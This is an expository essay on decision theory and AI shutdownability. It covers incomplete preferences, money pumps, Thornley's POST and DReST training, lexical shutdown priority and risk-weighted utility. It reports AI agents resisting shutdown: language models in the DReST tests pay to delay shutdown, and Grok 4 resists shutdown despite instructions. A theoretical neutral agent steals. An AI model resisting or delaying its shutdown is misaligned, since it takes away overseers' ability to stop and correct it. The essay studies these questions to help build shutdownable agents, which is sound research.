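In the single-souring scheme, the agent could end up with A+, B or A. The rule excludes A, so the agent either keeps A+ or swaps once and stops at B. In the single-sweetening scheme, it makes the first swap and ends up with B or A+. Against Gustafsson's four offers, it refuses to pay and ends up with A or B. If it has turned down the free swap to B, it won't pay a dollar for B later.

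The drawback of this rule is that the agent's choices depend on its history. Suppose two agents with the same preferences both hold B, and a trader offers each of them A. The first agent gave up A+ to get B, so it must refuse. The second started with B, so it may accept. A forecaster who knows their preferences and the current offer, but not their past trades, will miss this difference.

Gustafsson objects that the first agent is honouring a sunk cost, since A+ is no longer available. This objection is weaker here than against the resolute professor, who had to keep a contract even though she preferred the one on offer. Thornley's agent uses its past only to make choices that its preferences don't settle. Thornley proves that this never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later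 choices.

The rule also requires memory, which is limited in bounded agents. An AI agent that loses its record of giving up A+ in an earlier trade may accept A.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result with a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given what is still available, and may follow any that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen shows that such an agent avoids both forced losses and losses that its preferences merely allow, whether it plans naively or by working backwards. A resolute agent avoids them too, since it never carries out a plan that looked worse than another at the start. The proofs assume only Suzumura consistency.

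The result also holds under uncertainty. For naive planners, Petersen must assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result holds without that assumption for agents that reason backwards, provided they use the new rule. Petersen gives a case in which an agent that reasons backwards with the ordinary standard of acceptability may end up with something worse than it could have had.

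### Committees and contracts

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier proposed a different reading of gaps, in which an agent with a gap between two options keeps whichever it already has. We can picture such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto a trade. The career-chooser becomes a committee of two, in which the member with u₁ vetoes swapping A+ for B and the member with u₂ vetoes swapping B for A+. Wentworth argued that such committees can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options, and that they don't throw away resources.

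He took financial markets as his main example. Traders exchange goods only when it leaves none of them worse off, and the market's later behaviour depends on how wealth came to be distributed among them. The market therefore has no utility function, even if every trader has one.

The committee never makes the first swap, which protects it from the single-souring scheme but makes it fail in the single-sweetening scheme. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes a system that nobody can drain of resources from one that also never passes up a guaranteed gain. For example, a system might refuse to trade one mushroom for one pepper and also refuse to trade one pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can exploit these refusals, but the system would have gained a mushroom by accepting both trades.

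The researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that such missed gains matter. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences will commit itself in advance to more complete ones. Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who have to share a pizza. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to A+, A and B.

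Suppose that on 40 out of 100 occasions John and David hold a mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy in exchange, and on the other 60 they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David the second, so they eat mushroom 40 times and anchovy 60 times. They could instead sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and a random draw at the signing gives David a two-thirds chance of losing his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. On average they would then eat anchovy 60 times and pepperoni 40 times. David's average utility would rise from 2.2 to 2.6 and John's from 1.4 to 1.8.

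Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract of this type is available whenever preferences show the pattern of A+, A and B. An agent that keeps accepting such contracts will end up with preferences that a utility function can describe. If they are right, gaps are unstable in capable agents, and forecasts based on expected utility still apply. They also conclude that developers can't rely on gaps for safety, for example to stop an agent from resisting shutdown, unless someone finds a way around the argument.

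Thornley answers that the argument assumes a particular decision rule, under which John and David veto any trade that either of them dislikes at that moment, without considering what the trade might lead to. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and sees that it can swap A for B and then B for A+ will make the first swap even without a contract. It never settles for A, so a contract would not improve its outcome.

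If the agent can't see the later offer, it will sometimes miss A+, but it won't know that it has, and so has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell had noticed this tension themselves, since their committee members look ahead when they sign a contract but not when they trade. They reply that this mismatch can arise when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that training might remove gaps in this way, but adds that a far-sighted designer could also choose to put gaps in.

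Even a far-sighted designer doesn't always gain by closing a gap. Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two situations. In the first, it can take A, or take B and then be able to swap it for A+. In the second, it can take B, or take A and then be able to swap it for an improved version of B. The agent misses an improvement if it takes A in the first situation or B in the second. If the two situations are equally likely and the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing it to A or to B makes no difference. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to B cuts the chance of missing out to 0.4. An agent that looks ahead and follows the Caprice Rule never misses out in either situation.

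Wentworth's best rejoinder is that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley extends the rule to such cases by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the career-chooser holds A and can swap it for B, with a 50 per cent chance of a later opportunity to swap B for A+, which it would take. The first swap is then worth 5.3 on u₁ and 5.2 on u₂, while A is worth 6 and 4. The agent has a preferential gap between swapping and keeping A, so it does nothing wrong by its own standards if it keeps A. Some critics think keeping A is a mistake, since swapping could never leave the agent with anything it ranks below A and might bring A+. This criticism assumes that an agent must prefer any gamble of that kind, which Thornley shows leads to cyclic preferences. His answer therefore still works when offers are uncertain, as long as the agent has some idea of what they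 might be.

### Do the gaps last?

Wentworth also objected to Petersen's result. He argued that once an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so the gap disappears at the start. Petersen replied that picking an option once doesn't create a preference for it. An agent that chooses B from a menu of A, A+ and B may choose A+ when offered the same menu again.

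An observer can sometimes tell an agent with incomplete preferences from one with complete preferences. Suppose an agent swaps A for B, later swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for an improved version of B. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would not do this, because the first two swaps would show that it is indifferent between A and B, so it should accept the improved B. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule may do all three, because it never ends up with anything worse than an option it gave up. Inside a money pump, however, the same agent may look as if it has a settled preference between A and B, since it keeps B when offered A.

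Petersen examined how far unforeseen opportunities can narrow an agent's choices. If the opportunities involve only familiar options, the agent's choices among the acceptable ones remain arbitrary. New options can narrow its choices, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent ranks all the options within each class but none across classes. Then the number of options open to arbitrary choice never falls below the number of classes, however long the agent trades. The career example doesn't meet this condition, because a large enough raise makes the accountant's job better than the musician's. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the choice between A and B stays arbitrary.

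One participant in the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem* still thinks it is an open question whether a rule like Caprice reliably keeps an agent's observable preferences incomplete. Thornley himself raises a related worry. An agent that prefers A to B has a reason to resist any change that would reverse this preference, since it would then choose what it now considers worse. If the agent instead has a gap between A and B, neither choice is worse by its present standards, so it has no such reason to resist change and may let the gap close even if nothing pushes it to. The money pump gives a far-sighted agent little reason to remove its gaps, but a forecaster can't assume that the gaps will survive further training or self-modification.

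### What a forecaster can and can't predict

Suppose we know the set U, and we know that the agent compares whole plans and carries out the one it picks. We can predict that it won't choose an option if another available option does better on at least one function in U and no worse on the rest. If only one option remains, we can predict the choice exactly. For example, a teaching career that scores 8 for love and 6 for money is worth 6.8 on u₁ and 7.2 on u₂. If we add it to a menu of A, A+ and B, the agent will choose it, despite the gap between the other careers.

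We can still make many ordinary forecasts when an agent's preferences have small gaps. Suppose the agent in the holiday example has a preference gap between Bangkok and any 72 to 78 per cent chance of Cardiff, instead of being indifferent at 75 per cent. Every function in U then gives Bangkok a utility between 0.72 and 0.78 on the earlier scale. We can still predict that the agent will choose Bangkok over a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff. We can also predict that it will choose a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff over an 85 per cent chance of Cardiff, because the coin flip is worth at least 0.86. But we can no longer predict whether it will choose Bangkok or a 74 per cent chance of Cardiff.

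The more the functions in U disagree, the less we can predict. Suppose the outcomes are sums of money and U contains every function that rises with money. The agent then ranks two lotteries only when one stochastically dominates the other. It will take a 60 per cent chance of $100 over a 50 per cent chance of $100, but we can't predict whether it will take the 50 per cent chance or a certain $40. Similarly, we can still predict that an agent with incomplete preferences will gather resources if every function in U favours having more of them.

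We need to know the agent's rule for gaps, not just the set U, to predict which option it will choose inside a gap or how often it will choose each one. The table gives the possible results of four such rules in the three schemes. The cautious planner follows Gustafsson's two assumptions, and the short-sighted agent picks at random whenever a swap falls inside a gap.

| Rule for gaps | Starts with A+, offers of B then A | Starts with A, offers of B then A+ | Starts with A, Gustafsson's four offers |
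|---|---|---|---|
| Committee with vetoes | A+ | A | A |
| Short-sighted random choice | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ | A, B, or B with $1 less |
| Cautious planning | A+ | B or A+ | A with $1 less |
| Caprice Rule | A+ or B | B or A+ | A or B |

All four agents have the same preferences. The committee is the easiest to predict, because it keeps what it has in every scheme. Only the agent that follows the Caprice Rule never ends up with something worse than it could have had, but in all three schemes either of two results is possible for it. If we also know that the agent settles its gaps by tossing a fair coin, we can predict how often each result will occur over many trials, but not the result of any single trial.

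## Breaking an axiom on purpose to make shutdown behaviour predictable

Preference gaps usually make an agent harder to predict, but Thornley proposes using them to make its shutdown behaviour easier to predict. He wants developers to train agents to have preference gaps between futures in which they shut down at different times. If he is right, we can predict that such an agent won't use any resources to change when it shuts down, even if we know little about its goals.

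How an agent with complete preferences treats its shutdown button depends on its goals. Thornley proved in 2024, under several further assumptions, that such an agent will try to stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens afterwards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* derives the same result in a different setting. An agent that makes fine enough distinctions to be useful will often have one of these two preferences.

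### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the time until then. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, by two conditions:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
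2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

This section defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y.

For example, an agent that cares only about paperclips may prefer making five before a noon shutdown to making four. If it satisfies POST, it has no preference between either of these outcomes and making 50 before a midnight shutdown, so it gains nothing by its own standards from delaying shutdown until midnight.

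POST alone doesn't give the forecast we want, because an agent that can delay shutdown with certainty and without giving anything up will choose at random whether to do it. But Thornley points out that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will shut down, so each of its actions leaves some chance of every trajectory length. He first extends POST to lotteries, using acyclicity, Negative Dominance and one further condition. He then adds his most important premise, that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. For instance, someone who has no preference between the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

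Together these imply a condition called Neutrality, which applies to two lotteries that give some probability to the same lengths. If the first is at least as good as the second given each length, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses the first. In Thornley's example, resisting shutdown loses the agent a paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
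|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that yields one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late.

The forecast also requires that, for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good given each length and better given at least one. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, since resistance uses up time, energy or computing power. He describes two kinds of exception. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Or it might take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If it therefore expected to make more paperclips after resisting and surviving, resisting would be better given late shutdown and worse given early shutdown,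 and Neutrality would no longer determine its choice.

### Predicting the rest of a neutral agent's behaviour

Neutrality also leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose one action earns the user $1 now, while another earns nothing now but $3 later if the agent is still running. The first is better if shutdown comes early, and the second if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among lotteries of any single length. He also assumes transitivity and a weak form of independence across lengths. The agent then calculates an action's expected utility given each length and adds up the results, ignoring how likely each length is. The first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

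Such an agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. A forecaster who knows its utilities can predict its choices as precisely as an ordinary maximiser's, but some of its choices are bad. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent, and an agent that avoids early shutdown earns a further $100. The neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early, even though the expected total is $3 for stealing and $100 for working. Thornley accepts that neutral agents are reckless in this way, but replies that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal.

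Neutral agents violate independence as well as completeness, so the forecast has an exception. Suppose an agent will earn $2 and then learn the result of a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the agent is shut down late but earns nothing more. If it lands tails, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of early shutdown, and earns another $3 if it avoids that. Before the flip, it can build a robot that would cut the 80 per cent chance to 20 per cent. Given early shutdown, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. Given late shutdown, it earns $2.50 on average without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes the $5 outcome a larger share of the late shutdowns. A neutral agent will therefore build the robot if it is free, though it wouldn't pay to resist shutdown once it knew how the coin had landed. If it weights early and late shutdown equally, it will pay up to about 42 cents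 for the robot. Thornley expects such commitments to cost enough in practice to deter most agents.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a way to train agents to satisfy POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same environment several times and can't tell the rounds apart. In each round it earns a fraction of the best score possible for the length it chose. The trainer multiplies that fraction by

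λ^(N − (i − 1)/k),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the round, k is the number of available lengths, and N counts the earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length.

If λ = 0.9 and an agent has chosen the longer of two lengths in three of the first four rounds, then in the fifth a perfect long run earns 0.9 and a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent would do best by evening out its choices, but it doesn't know which round it is in, so it can't alternate on purpose. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then do as well as possible for that length.

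They measure the two parts of this policy separately. The Neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the probability of the first length, and so on. With two lengths, a 50/50 agent scores 1. A 90/10 agent scores 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47, and an agent that always chooses the same length scores 0. The score measures randomness between lengths, so a high score doesn't by itself show that an agent satisfies the Neutrality condition.

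The Usefulness score is the fraction of the best possible result that the agent is expected to achieve, given the run length it chose. In one training environment, a small grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the default shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 3. An agent that presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin within reach scores 1 on both measures. Taking a coin worth 1 in the short runs instead would lower its Usefulness to 0.75.

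The first experiments used nine grids and agents that looked up their action probabilities in a table. These agents learned to be useful and neutral, and they didn't need many more rounds to learn to collect coins effectively than agents with an ordinary reward did.

### Tests on neural networks and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 for Neutrality with both algorithms, and 0.67 and 0.64 for Usefulness. DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for Neutrality, and 0.74 for Usefulness with both algorithms. A 79/21 split would give a Neutrality score of 0.75. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

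They also trained language models, but in October 2026 they reported that sensitivity to the order of the options had caused part of their earlier results. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first can look random when the order changes. For the revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, they randomised the order and repeated the experiment on four new models. A typical training prompt let the model choose to shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one scoring 9 or 7. DReST rewarded the models for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9.

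The researchers then tested whether this training carried over to lotteries. In one test prompt, the model had a 65 per cent chance of early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35 per cent chance of late shutdown with a score of 9. By writing a script, it could cut the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but its scores would fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral agent would refuse to write it. Each cell in the table gives the result after training with an ordinary reward, then the result after DReST.

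| Model | Neutrality score | Pays to delay shutdown | Pays when the expected gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03, 0.80 | 87%, 68% | 71%, 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02, 0.76 | 98%, 93% | 91%, 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06, 0.65 | 86%, 66% | 76%, 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04, 0.88 | 94%, 75% | 93%, 71% |

The Neutrality scores are high, since with only eight answers per prompt, even a perfect 50/50 agent would average about 0.90. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. Most of the randomness remained when the researchers kept the options in a fixed order.

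DReST made all four models less willing to pay for a delay, but they still paid in 66 to 93 per cent of their answers on the main test. The theory predicts that an agent satisfying POST and the further premises will never pay, so either the models' lack of preference between lengths doesn't extend to lotteries, or they violate the premise about paying to change probabilities. A forecaster who had measured only how randomly they chose between shutdown times would have badly underestimated how often they pay.

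Noise alone doesn't seem to explain the reduction, because it would push the rates towards 50 per cent, and two models fell below that when the expected gain was small. The DReST models also still changed the time of shutdown in at least 95 per cent of answers when this raised the score for one length without lowering it for the other. But the researchers had no equally random model without DReST for comparison, and all the choices were about written scenarios.

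### The tax dodger and the cost of neutrality

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger. The dodger reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid. His mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley had already answered a similar objection. He discusses the decision theorist James Joyce's example of a shady character who asks a car owner for $10 to protect the car. The owner should pay, because they would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. An agent that satisfies POST doesn't prefer a late shutdown with two paperclips to an early shutdown with one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

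But the user may have such a preference, and Thorstad's stronger objection is about what the user loses. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, a DReST agent that splits its choices evenly collects 50.5 coins on average. An agent that always takes the long run collects 100, yet both have a Usefulness score of 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which they plan to test. Outside the grids, a neutral agent wouldn't spend even a cent to stay on for a job worth $100 to its user. The user can avoid much of this loss by leaving the agent running, but only if they know about the job.

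Thorstad also doubts that POST is needed. Thornley's 2024 theorem assumes that an agent has no intrinsic preference about whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that respects people's wishes might prefer to keep running and still stop when someone asks, just as Thorstad's dog likes to eat things off the ground but drops them on command. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thornley argues that trainers can reward POST more accurately than respect for human wishes, because they can easily observe when a trajectory ends. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and other conditions generalise, which would test this claim.

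### Putting the shutdown instruction strictly first

Another proposal drops the continuity axiom. The agent ranks options first by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. Economists call this lexical priority. Let A be obeying with a task score of 10, B obeying with a score of 5, and C evading shutdown with a score of 100. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some mixture of A and C that is as good as B. But A alone is better than B, and any mixture with a chance of C is worse, so no such mixture exists.

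The agent ranks lotteries by two expected utilities, one for obedience and one for the task, and compares the task utilities only when the obedience utilities are equal. No single real-valued utility function can represent this ranking by its expected value. Paired utilities like these are non-Archimedean, meaning that some differences are infinitely larger than others.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for this structure with a model in which a robot tries only to satisfy a human's preferences, which it learns from the human's choices. The paper first assumes that the human's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so that total utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. It finds that the robot can't be both useful and reliably shutdownable unless the value of shutting down depends on what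 the human has just said. To guarantee that the robot never evades an instruction for the sake of its task, obeying must also be worth infinitely more than any gain on the task.

This solution assumes that the robot already has the right priority and can recognise evasion. The paper acknowledges that a robot would have difficulty learning from preference data that the value of shutdown depends on the instruction. Stating the priority in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it either. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the model Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 2 per cent of the time after being told to put shutdown above everything else.

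If an agent did have this priority, we could predict that it would obey whenever it was certain which actions counted as obeying. When it was uncertain, we could predict that it would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make a failure to shut down slightly less likely, just as Gustafsson's candy-bar buyer pays to remove any risk of death. Almost every action slightly changes the chance of such a failure, so the task might never affect the agent's choices.

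A designer could tell the agent to ignore small differences in risk, such as those under one in a million, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose options X, Y and Z have risks of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 in a million and task scores of 1, 2 and 3. The agent prefers Y to X and Z to Y for their higher scores, but prefers X to Z for its lower risk. Counting every risk below one in a million as zero avoids the cycle, but the agent will then take any such risk to raise its task score even slightly. Over a thousand actions, these risks could add up to almost one in a thousand.

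## Risk-weighted utility and the independence axiom

An agent with incomplete preferences can't rank some pairs of options. An agent that violates independence may rank every pair, but its ranking of two gambles can depend on results that the gambles share. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in 1953. In it, an agent chooses between gambles A and B, and between gambles C and D. A draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the result of each gamble.

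| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reports that most people prefer A to B and D to C. A differs from B only on tickets 1 to 11, and C differs from D on the same tickets in the same way. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. With u($0) = 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11u($1 million) is greater than 0.10u($5 million), and preferring D to C means that it is less, so no utility function can satisfy both.

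People who choose this way often say that A guarantees a million, while C and D will both probably pay nothing, so they may as well try for the larger prize. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which about 40 per cent of subjects made the Allais choices, but 80 per cent picked this reasoning as more logical than the argument for independence. In a second version, 50 per cent picked it.

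Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses: calling the choices irrational, giving up expected utility theory, or redescribing the outcomes. For example, getting nothing after turning down a sure million might be a worse outcome than just getting nothing. Redescription preserves the theory but brings back the triviality problem.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

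We can calculate expected utility in steps. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility, which adjusts those probabilities before multiplying. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) has the same form. If a lottery's outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

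REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The risk function r takes a probability and returns a weight. It never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², improvements that the agent is unlikely to get are weighted by less than their probability, so the agent avoids risk.

Suppose a bet is equally likely to lose 100 or win 200, and utility equals money. Its expected utility is 50. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted utility is −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25, so the agent would rather lose 24 for certain than take the bet. With this r, the agent values a gamble at the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from it.

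The same function fits the Allais choices if the three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, while C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02.

Quiggin's model takes probabilities as given. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) describes a representation theorem that derives probabilities, u and r from preferences alone, using weaker axioms than expected utility theory needs. The theorem determines the probabilities and r uniquely, and u up to the choice of zero and unit. Buchak also argues that preferences satisfying these axioms are rational, because people can reasonably differ over how much a chance of doing well makes up for a risk of doing badly.

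### What remains predictable

The agent still has a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes and of lotteries. *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (Wang and Wu, 2025) notes that the agent also respects stochastic dominance. This is because moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones never lowers the chance of doing at least as well as any given outcome, and r never gives a higher chance a lower weight. These properties aren't enough to predict that the agent will avoid every gamble that only spreads results out around the same average. When u and r are smooth, that prediction also requires u to be concave and r to be convex.

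In the holiday example, the forecast that depended on independence can now fail. The agent was indifferent between Bangkok and a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff, so if r(p) = p², Bangkok's utility is 0.75², or about 0.56. A coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff is worth about 0.67, and an 85 per cent chance of Cardiff is worth about 0.72, so the agent takes the second gamble.

A forecaster who has estimated both functions can predict choices among new gambles. For example, this agent values an equal chance of each city the same as a 55 per cent chance of Cardiff, so it will choose a 57 per cent chance of Cardiff over the equal chance. Estimating the functions takes more data, however, because the indifference at 75 per cent now shows only that u(Bangkok) equals r(0.75), without fixing either number.

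The extra function also makes the theory less restrictive. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that risk-weighted utility permits every preference that expected utility theory permits and many more. Of the four possible pairs of strict preferences in the Allais problem, expected utility theory allows two, A with C and B with D. Risk-weighted utility allows all four, although a convex r rules out preferring both B to A and C to D.

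Restricting the shape of r recovers some predictive power, but the restriction may be wrong. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss another common pattern, in which most people take a certain $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. No function of the form r(p) = pᵏ fits both choices, because it makes r(0.2)/r(0.25) equal to r(0.8)/r(1). If utility equals money, r(p) = (p + p²)/2 fits both.

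Koch and colleagues instead explain the pattern with a utility function that also depends on what the rejected option would have paid. Both explanations can fit these choices but predict different choices in new cases, so the Allais pattern alone doesn't establish that an agent weights outcomes by rank.

### The same preferences, three courses of action

Suppose the Allais draw now has two stages. The agent first learns whether its ticket is between 12 and 100. If it is, the agent gets $1 million. If not, the agent chooses between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1. Before the first stage, it can buy a contract that commits it to taking the $1 million. The fee lowers its utility by 0.005.

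At the start, planning to take the $1 million amounts to gamble A, worth 1, and planning to gamble amounts to B, worth 0.9901, so the agent prefers the safe plan. But once it learns that its ticket is between 1 and 11, the gamble gives it a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and it prefers to gamble.

| Planning | Buys the contract? | Action if the ticket is between 1 and 11 | Value of the whole course at the start |
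|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Takes $1 million | 0.995 |
| Resolute | No | Takes $1 million | 1 |

To predict which of these courses the agent would take, someone who knew u, r and every probability would still need to know how it plans.

An expected utility maximiser has no such conflict. Both before and after the news, its choice depends only on whether u($1 million) is greater than 10/11 of u($5 million). As long as its utilities stay the same, all three planning rules lead it to the same action.

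If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, the risk-weighted agent prefers to gamble at both stages, so the conflict also disappears. A resolute agent that holds one of the first 11 tickets will therefore take the $1 million if the other tickets would have paid $1 million, and gamble if they would have paid nothing. As with the agent that follows the Caprice Rule, we can't predict its choice from its present options alone.

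### Refusing free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off by its own estimate. The agent can always ignore what it learns, and if some possible result would lead it to a better choice, its expected utility goes up. The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and that obtaining the information changes nothing else.

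Suppose an agent can launch a project that gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. The chance of success is 26 per cent, so the agent would rather do nothing. A free test comes back positive 20 per cent of the time. The chance of success is 90 per cent after a positive result and 10 per cent after a negative one. An expected utility maximiser takes the test and launches only after a positive result. This plan has an 18 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 2 per cent chance of losing 100, so the test is worth 16.

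Buchak showed in 2010 that a risk-weighted agent may turn down such information. With r(p) = p², the agent would value the project at −100 + 0.9² × 200 = 62 after a positive result, and would launch it. Before the test, however, it values the plan to launch after a positive result at −100 + 0.98² × 100 + 0.18² × 100 = −0.72, which is worse than doing nothing, because the 2 per cent chance of a misleading result outweighs the 18 per cent chance of a gain. A sophisticated agent knows that it would launch after a positive result, so it refuses the test. A resolute agent could take the test and still do nothing, while a naive one might take it intending to do nothing and then launch.

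A forecast that agents will gather free information whatever their goals therefore needs independence or a suitable premise about planning. Respect for stochastic dominance, a much weaker condition, is enough if the test reveals for certain whether the project would succeed. The agent would then end up with the better result in every case, so taking the test would stochastically dominate refusing it, and even a sophisticated agent with r(p) = p² would take it. Forecasts based on Good's theorem can fail when the evidence is weak or misleading. In practice, gathering information also takes time and computing power, so we can't predict from Good's theorem alone how much of it even an expected utility maximiser will gather.

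### Objections to risk-weighted utility

Critics object that an agent whose preferences reverse partway through a plan can't be fully rational. The sophisticated agent above, for example, paid for a contract when it could have taken the $1 million for free. A defender can reply that the agent acted sensibly given what it expected to do later, as Ulysses did when he asked to be tied up. A defender could also say that a rational agent would be resolute and lose nothing, but this reply faces Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice.

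The philosopher James Joyce raises a related problem about bets. Suppose Jacob's utility equals money and his risk function is r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30 per cent chance occurs. A second offers him 50 cents to take the other side of the same bet. If Jacob considers the bets separately, the first is worth only 9 cents to him, and he would want 51 cents to accept the second. If he rejects both, he misses the certain gain of 40 cents he would get by accepting both.

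Buchak replies that Jacob should evaluate the bets together. If he knows that both offers are coming, he will accept both. If he doesn't know, he may miss the gain, but he never knowingly turns down free money. This is a good defence of Jacob's rationality, but it doesn't protect a short-sighted AI agent from the loss. Training could penalise that loss if such pairs of offers came up often.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that $1 million is itself a gamble, since its value depends on what happens to the person who receives it. Expected utility theory lets us replace that gamble with its average utility, but risk-weighted utility theory doesn't, because it applies r to the probabilities of the final outcomes. They gave each prize a bell-shaped spread of utilities around 0, 1 or 2. When the standard deviation was 0.2 or more, no function of the form r(p) = pᵏ produced the Allais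 choices.

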